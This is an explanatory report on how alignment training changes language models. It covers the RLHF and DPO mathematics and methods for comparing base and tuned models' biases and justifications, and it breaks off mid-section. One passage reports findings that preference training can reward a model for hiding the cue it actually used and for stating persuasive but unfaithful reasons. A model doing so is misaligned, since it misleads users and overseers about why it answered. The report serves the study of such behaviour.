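# Does alignment training make language models' reasons transparent or their biases persistent?

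## What alignment training does, and what counts as a transparent reason or a bias

Alignment training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. It comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge amount of text. It accounts for much of what people notice about a chatbot, such as its politeness, its refusals and its tendency to explain its answers. Part of this training rewards answers that people prefer, or that other models choose on their behalf.

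A model trained to please readers will often give reasons for its answers, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answers. It may also keep moral and framing biases from its pretraining text, or acquire new ones from the preferences it learned. Finding out what alignment training did requires comparing the *base model*, which is the language model after pretraining and before any alignment training, with the *tuned model*, which is the same model afterwards. Papers also call the tuned model the aligned, instruct or chat model. Many authors use "post-training" for everything that happens between the two.

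### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It can then continue any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

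Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after pretraining. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers leave the prompt out of the calculation so that it learns to produce only replies. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models, so it can pick up those models' habits.

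Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. From many such pairs, developers train a *reward model*, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number predicting how much raters would like the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Lambert stresses that SFT rewards matching a given text token by token, whereas preference training scores whole answers and also pushes the model away from bad ones.

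Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can instead train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

Developers now also use AI models and programs, not just human judgments, as sources of reward. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, while a judgment by a strong model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list. Other developers have a model grade each answer against a rubric for that prompt. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, developers reward correctness directly, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable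 rewards. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. "Bias" here has its statistical sense of errors that lean consistently one way, which do not average out over a large dataset. Lambert warns that these systematic errors can have unintended effects on the model.

Current training recipes use these methods together. Some developers now train several specialist models and then train one final model to combine their skills. A model described as "tuned" may therefore have gone through several kinds of training, so a difference between it and its base model does not by itself show which stage caused the difference.

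### How a preference becomes a probability

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$. The function $r(x,y)$ gives the score of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has one score per answer and doesn't include who the annotator was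 or why they preferred one answer. If annotators tend to like answers with a certain slant, the scores will tend to favour that slant.

The language model then trains toward this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ means "average") over prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's own answers. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the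 new model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, training can push the model toward repetition or nonsense that scores well, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

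The tuned model $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all answers $y$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective gives a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi$ maximizes the objective when it equals that distribution.

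The tuned model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the reference model is normally the model after SFT rather than the raw base model. A real training run only approaches this ideal solution.

DPO follows from the same equation. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. This leaves a formula for human preferences in terms of two language models, and developers can fit it directly.

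### What reweighting implies

For two competing answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, the solution takes a form that bears directly on bias. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_a\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)}{\beta}$$

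The first answer's lead after training equals its lead before training plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Suppose the first answer, $y_a$, is stereotyped and the second, $y_b$, is neutral. If the reward model scores them equally, the lead stays the same however long training runs. If it scores the stereotyped answer slightly higher, the lead grows, and a small $\beta$ can turn that slight preference into a large change in behaviour. The lead shrinks only if the reward model scores the neutral answer higher.

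Preference training under this objective thus redistributes probability among answers that the starting model could already give. Taken literally, this limit excludes very little, because a language model gives nearly every string of words some tiny probability. Li and Liu propose a more practical standard called accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. By this standard, training creates something new when it adds behaviours to the set, rather than making those already in it more frequent.

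Researchers still dispute how much of the gain from reinforcement learning reweighting explains, and most of their evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training raised average accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' top tokens differed, about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 29 school-mathematics problems for which a base model's most likely answer was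 wrong and the trained model's answer was right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Results on agents that search for information are mixed on whether training adds new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning shifted probability among search strategies the base model already had. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's searches much more, with 97.7% of search sequences appearing in none of the base model's attempts, compared with 83.9% after reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) describes a trained search agent that did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, and interprets this as new ability. But sixteen attempts is fairly few, and the base model might have caught up with more. Lambert accepts the reweighting view for light training recipes but doubts it for the heavy ones used to train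 frontier models.

The dispute matters less for biases than for mathematics. Any base model can already write "no", "his" or "do nothing", so preference training can make such answers more common without giving the model a new ability.

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer, so if a model reaches the same text by two different internal routes, both earn the same score. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, point out that a reward model, like a human judge, therefore cannot check whether a stated reason matches the process behind the answer. If raters punish an open admission ("I looked at the solution you told me to ignore") but cannot detect when a model does the same thing without saying so, training favours leaving the admission out. They also demonstrate this effect in experiments. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness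 vs. Plausibility*, argued earlier, without measuring the effect, that the demand for agreeable explanations may make explanations less true. The objective does not make false reasons inevitable, because training will favour the true reason when it is also the one raters like best.

### Transparent, persuasive, faithful

A *justification* is the set of reasons a model states for an answer, before or after giving it. People praise justifications for several qualities that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished readability, plausibility and faithfulness, and this report uses their division with slightly different names.

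A justification is *transparent* when the model states a reason and a reader can follow it. Transparency in this sense is a property of the text. Some authors use the word in a stronger sense, to mean that the stated reason accurately reflects what happens inside the model, and much of the confusion about tuned models comes from mixing up the two.

An explanation is *persuasive* when it convinces readers. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility and argue that human ratings of explanations measure only this. People cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it matches the model's workings; if they already understood the workings, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without matching the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its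 output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false.

A justification is *faithful* when it names what actually influenced the answer. Faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, and think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful one. Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process in the form of reasons, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. One common test uses a *counterfactual prompt*,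 in which the researcher removes or replaces a single cue. The researcher checks whether the answer changes, then looks for that cue in the justification. The *acknowledgement rate* is the share of responses that mention the cue.

Any of these qualities can occur without the others. "I said no because the question was phrased negatively" is clear and may be faithful, but it will persuade nobody that the answer was sound. A fluent paragraph on autonomy and harm may persuade most readers even if it had no bearing on the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. If the judge takes those reasons for the real ones, a persuasive but unfaithful justification may be the worst case, because a judge given no reasons would at least be on guard.

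### Four meanings of "persistent bias"

In this report, a bias is a systematic lean in a model's answers caused by something that shouldn't matter. A model may change its answer when a question is reworded but the facts stay the same (a framing effect). It may prefer harm through inaction to equal or smaller harm through action (omission bias), or lean toward "no" regardless of what "no" commits it to. It may also treat people differently based on their sex or occupation. Saying that such a bias persists after alignment training can mean any of the following.

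| Meaning | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from pretraining | Shows the bias | Shows it about as strongly |
| Strengthened by tuning | Shows the bias | Shows it more strongly |
| Introduced by tuning | Shows little or none | Shows the bias |
| Hidden from direct questions | May or may not show it | Looks fair when asked directly, shows the bias in indirect tasks |

When the reward neither favours nor penalises a bias, the formula predicts that the tuned model will keep it. A strengthened bias suggests that some stage of training favoured it, perhaps unintentionally. When training introduces a bias, an answer that was possible but rare in the base model becomes common.

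Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, offer a possible example of this last kind. They used the probabilities from 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Base models kept a clear lead when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so a difference in format cannot explain their lead. In one-shot games, however, tuned models won about four to one. Shapira and colleagues favour the explanation that tuning pulls a model toward behaviour people endorse and away from behaviour they exhibit, such as retaliation after a bad offer. The study measures how well models predict people, which is only indirect evidence about the choices a model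 makes when someone asks for its own verdict.

Hidden bias differs in kind from the other three because whether a bias is hidden depends on the test as well as the model. Tuning may teach a model to reject a stereotype when asked about it directly (*explicit* bias) without removing the stereotype from its answers on a word-association task (*implicit* bias). An evaluator who asks only direct questions would then wrongly conclude that the bias was gone. A hidden bias may also be kept, strengthened or new.

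### Why the question needs two measurements

A hypothetical example shows how a model's bias can increase while its stated reasons become less transparent. Suppose a researcher asks a base model and its tuned version, a hundred times each, to complete "The electrician apologised because ___ van had broken down" with "his" or "her" and give a reason. The base model writes "his" 70 times. Its reasons are fragmentary and often missing, but it occasionally adds "electricians are mostly guys". The tuned model writes "his" 90 times and always explains neatly that nothing in the sentence settles the matter, so it chose the pronoun that reads most smoothly.

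The researcher then replaces "electrician" with "person", and both models write "his" 50 times. The job title had therefore shifted the base model by 20 points and the tuned model by 40, so the tuned model's bias is twice as strong. Its justification never mentions the job title, although the base model's clumsy remark did. Most readers would still rate the tuned model's reasons as clearer, and probably as fairer too.

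A single score for "better reasoning" would hide these distinctions. Researchers first need to measure how far the answer moves when an irrelevant cue changes, in both the base model and the tuned one. They then need to check whether the justification names that cue, which they can't do until they know what moved the answer.

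## Setting up a fair comparison between a base model and its tuned version

A base model and its tuned version respond to questions differently, even when they would favour the same answer. The base model may respond with more questions, while the tuned model may refuse or write an essay. To compare their biases, a researcher has to convert both kinds of output into the same kind of number. Each choice in that conversion can create a difference unrelated to bias or hide a real difference in bias.

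The game study by Shapira and colleagues involved most of these choices. Its 120 pairs came from 23 model families. Its 10,050 human decisions came from bargaining over a sum of money (1,788), deciding whether to believe a seller (3,180), negotiating a price (1,182) and playing repeated two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma (3,900). The people played against language models but did not know this for certain.

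### Choosing the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. The best pair to compare is a base checkpoint and the tuned checkpoint that the developer made from it. If the two models differ in size or pretraining text, differences in their results may be due to those factors rather than to tuning.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a base model. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, "Qwen3-8B" is the tuned model and "Qwen3-8B-Base" is the base model, while in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, a name without a suffix refers to the base model. Some papers also use "base" for whatever model they started from, even if its developer had already instruction-tuned it. A researcher who mistakes such a model for a true base model will probably find a small difference and conclude that tuning does little. Researchers can usually find out which kind of model they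 have from the developer's documentation. They can also quickly check by giving the model half a sentence, since a refusal or a polite offer of help suggests that it has already been tuned.

Shapira and colleagues required both models in a pair to come from the same organisation, but this doesn't ensure that one was tuned directly from the other. Their list pairs one tuned CodeLlama model with both the general CodeLlama and a version specialised in Python, although at most one of these can be its immediate starting point. Another pair, SeaLLM-7B-v2 and SeaLLM-7B-v2.5, seem from their names to be two successive releases. A few such pairs among 120 matter little, but a study of a single pair would be invalid if that pair were mismatched.

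Many model families include both a base model and a final tuned version, but comparing the two shows only the total effect of tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B by sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouping answers with similar wording. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned model's into 3.58. The paper attributes this drop to instruction tuning and RLHF together, since comparing two checkpoints cannot separate their effects.

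A few developers, including the makers of the OLMo models, also release checkpoints from between the training stages. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave moral dilemmas to one version of an OLMo model after supervised fine-tuning and another after DPO. The first chose the option labelled "Case 2" 99% of the time and the second 96%, almost regardless of its content. DPO therefore cannot have introduced this bias. It is unclear whether fine-tuning did, because they did not test the base model.

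### Plain text or chat template

A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers showing where the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Tuned models are trained to answer inside this pattern, while base models are usually given the prompt as plain text. Testing each model in its usual format shows how it behaves in normal use, but the two models then differ in format as well as training. Using one format for both removes that difference, but one of the models then gets a format it isn't used to. If a difference in results disappears when the format changes, the template probably caused it.

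Shapira and colleagues tried all of these arrangements. Base models led 213 to 22, or 9.7 to 1, when each model received its usual format. They led 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's chat template. The difference in format may therefore explain part of the 9.7 to 1 ratio, but not why base models led.

Templates don't always help tuned models either. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Tuned models predicted the participants' responses worse with their own templates than without, especially in the Qwen3 family. They therefore used plain text for their main results, which gave the tuned models their best chance. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues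 (2025) similarly tested each tuned model with one plain and two chat-style prompts and reported the best result. Using the format that works best for the tuned model is sensible for anyone who expects that model to do worse, because it makes that conclusion harder to reach.

### Reading probabilities or sampling answers

Researchers can read a model's preference from its probabilities without having it write anything. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules of the game and the conversation so far, followed by an unfinished line of structured text that broke off just where the decision belonged. They then read the probabilities of the words that could come next and calculated

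$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{p(\text{accept})}{\sum_{d} p(d)}$$

where $d$ runs over the permitted decisions. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, then $p_{\text{accept}}$ is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Finally, they correlated these values with what people did, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

This method takes little compute, has no sampling noise, and suits base models, which only have to continue a text. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers adopted it partly because early base models followed instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpretable. But tuned models often begin with a preamble or a refusal, so the first word may be a poor guide to the final answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-word probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of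 tuned models, particularly on sensitive topics. The probabilities also depended more than the written answers did on the prompt's format and the position of the options. The unfinished line in the game study reduces this problem by starting the model in mid-answer, but it forces a choice that the model might have declined to make in conversation.

The alternative is to have both models write answers, which the researcher then classifies. This shows what users would see and works for models whose probabilities are not public, but it takes many more runs, and a base model's rambling answers can be hard to classify. A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. At 0.6, the setting Oh and Demberg used, a 70% preference between two one-word answers becomes about 80%. A researcher who wants to measure the strength of a preference should therefore use a temperature of 1 for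 both models.

Researchers can also ask a model to state percentages. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this with tuned models but read option probabilities from base models, because they judged that each method suited its models best. The models predicted how groups of people would divide their answers to questions from 20 datasets. On the scale used, 0 means no better than spreading the answers evenly and 100 means a perfect match. The tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base model 13.3, and tuned models generally did better above 10 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues read probabilities from both kinds of model, and in their tests the base Qwen2.5-72B predicted people better than any other model.

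The tasks also differed, since one study predicted the answers of groups and the other the responses of individuals. But the method of reading answers can have an effect this large by itself. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested models on statistics about the US population. Reading the probabilities of the answer options gave a best average score of 22 out of 100, while asking for the probability directly gave 41. If a study reads its base and tuned models differently, some of the gap between them may come from the method, so at least one method should be used on both.

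### Refusals and unusable outputs

Dividing by the total probability of the permitted words can hide the fact that a model was unlikely to use any of them. A model that gives "accept" a probability of 0.02 and "reject" 0.01 gets a $p_{\text{accept}}$ of 0.67, although it would almost certainly have written something else. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped a pair of models from a game if either put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted words. When they replaced the prompt's structured ending with a looser one such as "Answer:", the share of probability that base models put on those words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

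They also dropped pairs in which neither model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.3 with people's decisions. This second filter is harder to defend, because it selects pairs by the same measure used to compare the two models. The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allow 480 comparisons, and the two filters together removed more than half.

| Filters | Base wins | Tuned wins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
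| None | 380 | 100 | 3.8 to 1 |
| At least 80% of probability on permitted words | 284 | 50 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Both filters | 213 | 22 | 9.7 to 1 |

Base models win clearly in every row, so the filters did not create the result, though they greatly exaggerate it. The 3.8 to 1 ratio is a fairer summary of how often base models in this collection predict people better than their tuned versions do.

With written answers, the equivalent problem is refusal. Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier study's test on Llama 2 7B Chat and had to discard about a fifth of its answers as invalid. In their own variations on the test, the invalid answers were typically statements that the model could not choose between the two cases. They left out the larger Llama 2 13B Chat because it declined to choose in most dilemmas. Discarding refusals can skew the comparison unless they are random, and a tuned model is likely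 to refuse some kinds of question more than others.

It is safer to count refusal as an outcome and report its rate for both models. Suppose a tuned model answers 100 questions with 48 noes, 12 yeses and 40 refusals. Of the 60 usable answers, 80% are "no". If the model had been forced to answer every question, the share of noes could have been anywhere from 48% to 88%. If the base model says "no" 70% of the time and never refuses, we can't tell from these numbers which model leans more toward "no".

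### Order and labels of the options

Models can prefer an option because of its position or label, and an unbalanced test can make that preference look like a moral value. Oh and Demberg found this problem in a 2024 study by Takemoto, which gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses who survives. Takemoto concluded that most of the tested models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

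Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. They then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas, and nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

A model that always chooses the second option should show no moral preferences, so the reversal pointed to a fault in the test. The option that saved more people had appeared as Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2. A model would therefore seem to value saving more lives if it tended to pick the first option, and fewer if it tended to pick the second.

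After Oh and Demberg balanced the order, the OLMo models showed almost no preference on many of the moral dimensions. Larger models kept some preferences, though often not the ones Takemoto had reported. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of dilemmas. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason reliably about such dilemmas. That conclusion may be too strong for the largest model they tested this way, which seems to have had a fairly stable preference about species, though hardly any about gender. Its answer changed in 16% of cases on average when two options differed only in whether humans or pets survived, compared with 70% when they differed only in gender.

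The standard remedy is to present every question in every order and average the results. Plečko and colleagues did this with all possible assignments of letters to answers, or 120 random ones when there were more than 120. The separate results are worth keeping because the average can hide a model's preference for certain labels. If a model gives an option a probability of 0.2 when its label is A and 0.8 when its label is B, the average is 0.5. A model with no preference of any kind also averages 0.5, so tuning could create or remove a label preference without changing the average.

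A question with an obvious answer helps researchers tell whether a model is indifferent between the options or confused by the task. Oh and Demberg asked models to choose between killing pedestrians and avoiding them without harming anyone. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct chose correctly 99% of the time when the options had "Case" labels. Llama 2 7B Chat chose correctly 51% of the time with letter labels, about the same as guessing, so researchers can't infer its values from its letter answers to harder dilemmas. Researchers should give base models the same check, since a base model that does not understand the task can look impartial.

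### How many samples, and of what

With 100 sampled answers, an estimated share near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Plečko and colleagues cite this imprecision and the cost as reasons not to use sampling. The difference between two shares is even less certain because both have sampling error.

In the earlier example of the electrician's van, the job title moved the base model by 20 points and the tuned model by 40. That comparison rests on four shares, each from 100 samples: 70%, 50%, 90% and 50%. The margin on the 20-point difference between the models is

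$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3+0.5\times0.5+0.9\times0.1+0.5\times0.5}{100}} \approx 0.175$$

or 17.5 points. The tuned model's extra bias could therefore be as small as 2 or 3 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,200 samples for each share.

Taking more samples of one sentence only measures that sentence more precisely. To draw conclusions about gender and occupations in general, a researcher needs many sentences and should treat each sentence, not each sample, as the unit of evidence. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and a different random seed might have produced a somewhat different bias.

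### Are 235 comparisons independent?

The same problem affects the count of wins in the game study. Shapira and colleagues report that 213 wins out of 235 would have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But one pair can contribute up to four comparisons, one for each kind of game. Of the 120 pairs, 32 belong to the Qwen family, whose members share much of their developer's data and methods. Some pairs also share a checkpoint.

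Counting families instead of comparisons gives a more cautious estimate. Base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, with scores ranging from 17–0 for Llama to 5–3 for SmolLM. If each family were a coin toss, all seven would favour base models less than 1% of the time. This is still good evidence, though far weaker than the published figure suggests.

Model family matters even more in the lottery results. People in this test chose between two gambles, and tuned models predicted their choices better in 62 of 90 pairs, or 2.2 to 1. In the paper's results for individual pairs, however, the Qwen base models predicted better in 21 pairs and the tuned ones in 8, with three ties. The tuned model predicted better in all eight Llama pairs. The overall ratio thus depends on which families a researcher includes, and it would be rash to conclude that tuning in general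 helps models predict choices between gambles.

### Do tuned models predict what people endorse?

Shapira and colleagues believe that tuning favours approved behaviour over actual behaviour. The best evidence for this is that their result reverses within a game. Tuned models beat base models 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models win 82 to 4 from the second round on, once players have had a chance to resent each other's offers. Tuned models also win 57 to 14 in one-shot games, which fits this pattern.

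In these simple one-shot games, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices correlated most strongly with the equilibrium, at 0.62, followed by the tuned models' predictions at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28.

However, the one-shot result needs checking. In the paper's results for individual pairs, no model's predictions correlate above 0.16 with people's choices in these games. Correlations that low would fail the paper's filter of 0.3, and they are hard to reconcile with a clear advantage for tuned models.

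Another explanation for the base models' lead is that tuned models concentrate on a single answer while people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models and found that tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94), and tuning made predictions worse on the most divisive questions. This pattern could arise even if tuned models had no preference for approved behaviour.

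Narrowing cannot be the whole explanation, though. Binz and colleagues checked how often each model's most likely answer matched the participant's. This accuracy fell after tuning, which would not have happened if tuning had only made models more confident in the same answers. In the bargaining games, the correlation for Llama 3 70B went from 0.35 in the base model to −0.36 in the tuned one, a reversal that extra confidence alone is unlikely to produce.

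Another possibility is that tuned models make poorer use of what they have just read. Sorensen and colleagues gave models examples of a pattern, such as one person's earlier survey answers or a series of random numbers, and asked them to predict what came next. In 76 comparisons, tuning significantly lowered accuracy 35 times and raised it 7 times. Examples in the prompt caused no such trouble on ordinary tests of ability. Social approval cannot easily explain the failures with random numbers. A model with this weakness would do well in the first round of a game and fall behind as the history grew, just as the tuned models did.

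The results from Binz and colleagues also fit this explanation. They found that tuning made predictions worse in every area of psychology they examined, including economic games and risky choices, where Shapira and colleagues had found that tuned models predicted one-shot play better. Psych-201 includes data from the same research on one-shot games, but each of its prompts contains a participant's whole session, so the models can see that person's earlier choices. The two studies also scored predictions differently. Binz and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each actual response, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, while Shapira and colleagues used a correlation, which does not.

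The average gap between base and tuned models in Psych-201 is small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports averages by area from a chart in the study, ranging from 0.06 for economic games to 0.18 for the psychology of language. The gap has grown with newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training does not always weaken this ability, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did.

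Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models histories in which people behave exactly as social norms recommend. If tuned models fall behind elsewhere because they favour approved behaviour, they should do well on these histories, however long. But if they struggle to use what they have read, they should still lose ground as the history grows.

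## Testing whether wording changes the answer

A model can predict people's choices well without sharing their biases. Researchers test whether it shares them using a design from psychology. They write a control prompt and a treatment prompt that differ only in one element that shouldn't matter, and compare the answers. *CogBias* (2026), a collection of such tests, includes a question about how common a disease is. The treatment prompt first asks whether the figure is more or less than 80%. If the model then gives a higher estimate than it gives for the control prompt, it shows anchoring.

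*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers that fitted the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because a model that guesses at random between a biased and an unbiased option will choose the biased one about half the time.

### Scoring the difference

The simplest bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks a target option, minus the share of control prompts on which it does so. If the model picks the target 90% of the time with the biasing element and 70% without it, the score is 0.20. Scores range from 1, the strongest possible bias in the human direction, through 0, no bias, to −1, the strongest in the opposite direction. The job title in the electrician example, which shifted the tuned model's choices by 40 percentage points, would score 0.40.

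Ratings need a different formula. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, set in 200 management decisions. Models answered on a seven-point scale or in steps of ten percentage points, and each pair of answers received the score

$$m = \frac{k\,\big(|a_1-y_1| - |a_2-y_2|\big)}{\max\big(|a_1-y_1|,\ |a_2-y_2|\big)}$$

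Here $a_1$ is usually the control answer and $a_2$ the treatment answer. The reference points $y_1$ and $y_2$ allow a test to measure distance from a value other than zero. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. Most tests set both reference points to zero, which leaves $m = k(a_1-a_2)/\max(a_1,a_2)$.

Suppose a model reads that 80% of customers were satisfied with a product and rates the product 6 out of 7. It gives a 4 when it reads instead that 20% were dissatisfied. With $k = 1$, the score is (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33. The 20 models in the study averaged 0.41 on framing tests of this kind.

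Because the bias score divides by the larger answer, the same change in rating gets a lower score when the ratings are higher. A drop from 3 to 1 scores 0.67, while a drop from 7 to 5 scores 0.29. If tuning raises a model's ratings, its bias score can fall to less than half the base model's, even though wording still changes the rating by two points. The raw ratings are therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

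How researchers average bias scores can also change the result. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose options at random. Its positive and negative scores cancelled out to an average of about 0, which makes it look unbiased. When they ignored the signs, its average was 0.54, higher than the language models' 0.36. The signed average shows whether a model leans in a consistent direction, while the unsigned average also counts inconsistency. An inconsistent base model could therefore look better or worse than its tuned version, depending on which average a researcher reports.

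### Decoys, sure things and believable conclusions

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) adapted three classic experiments in *Instructed to Bias*, probably the first systematic comparison of base and tuned models on such tests.

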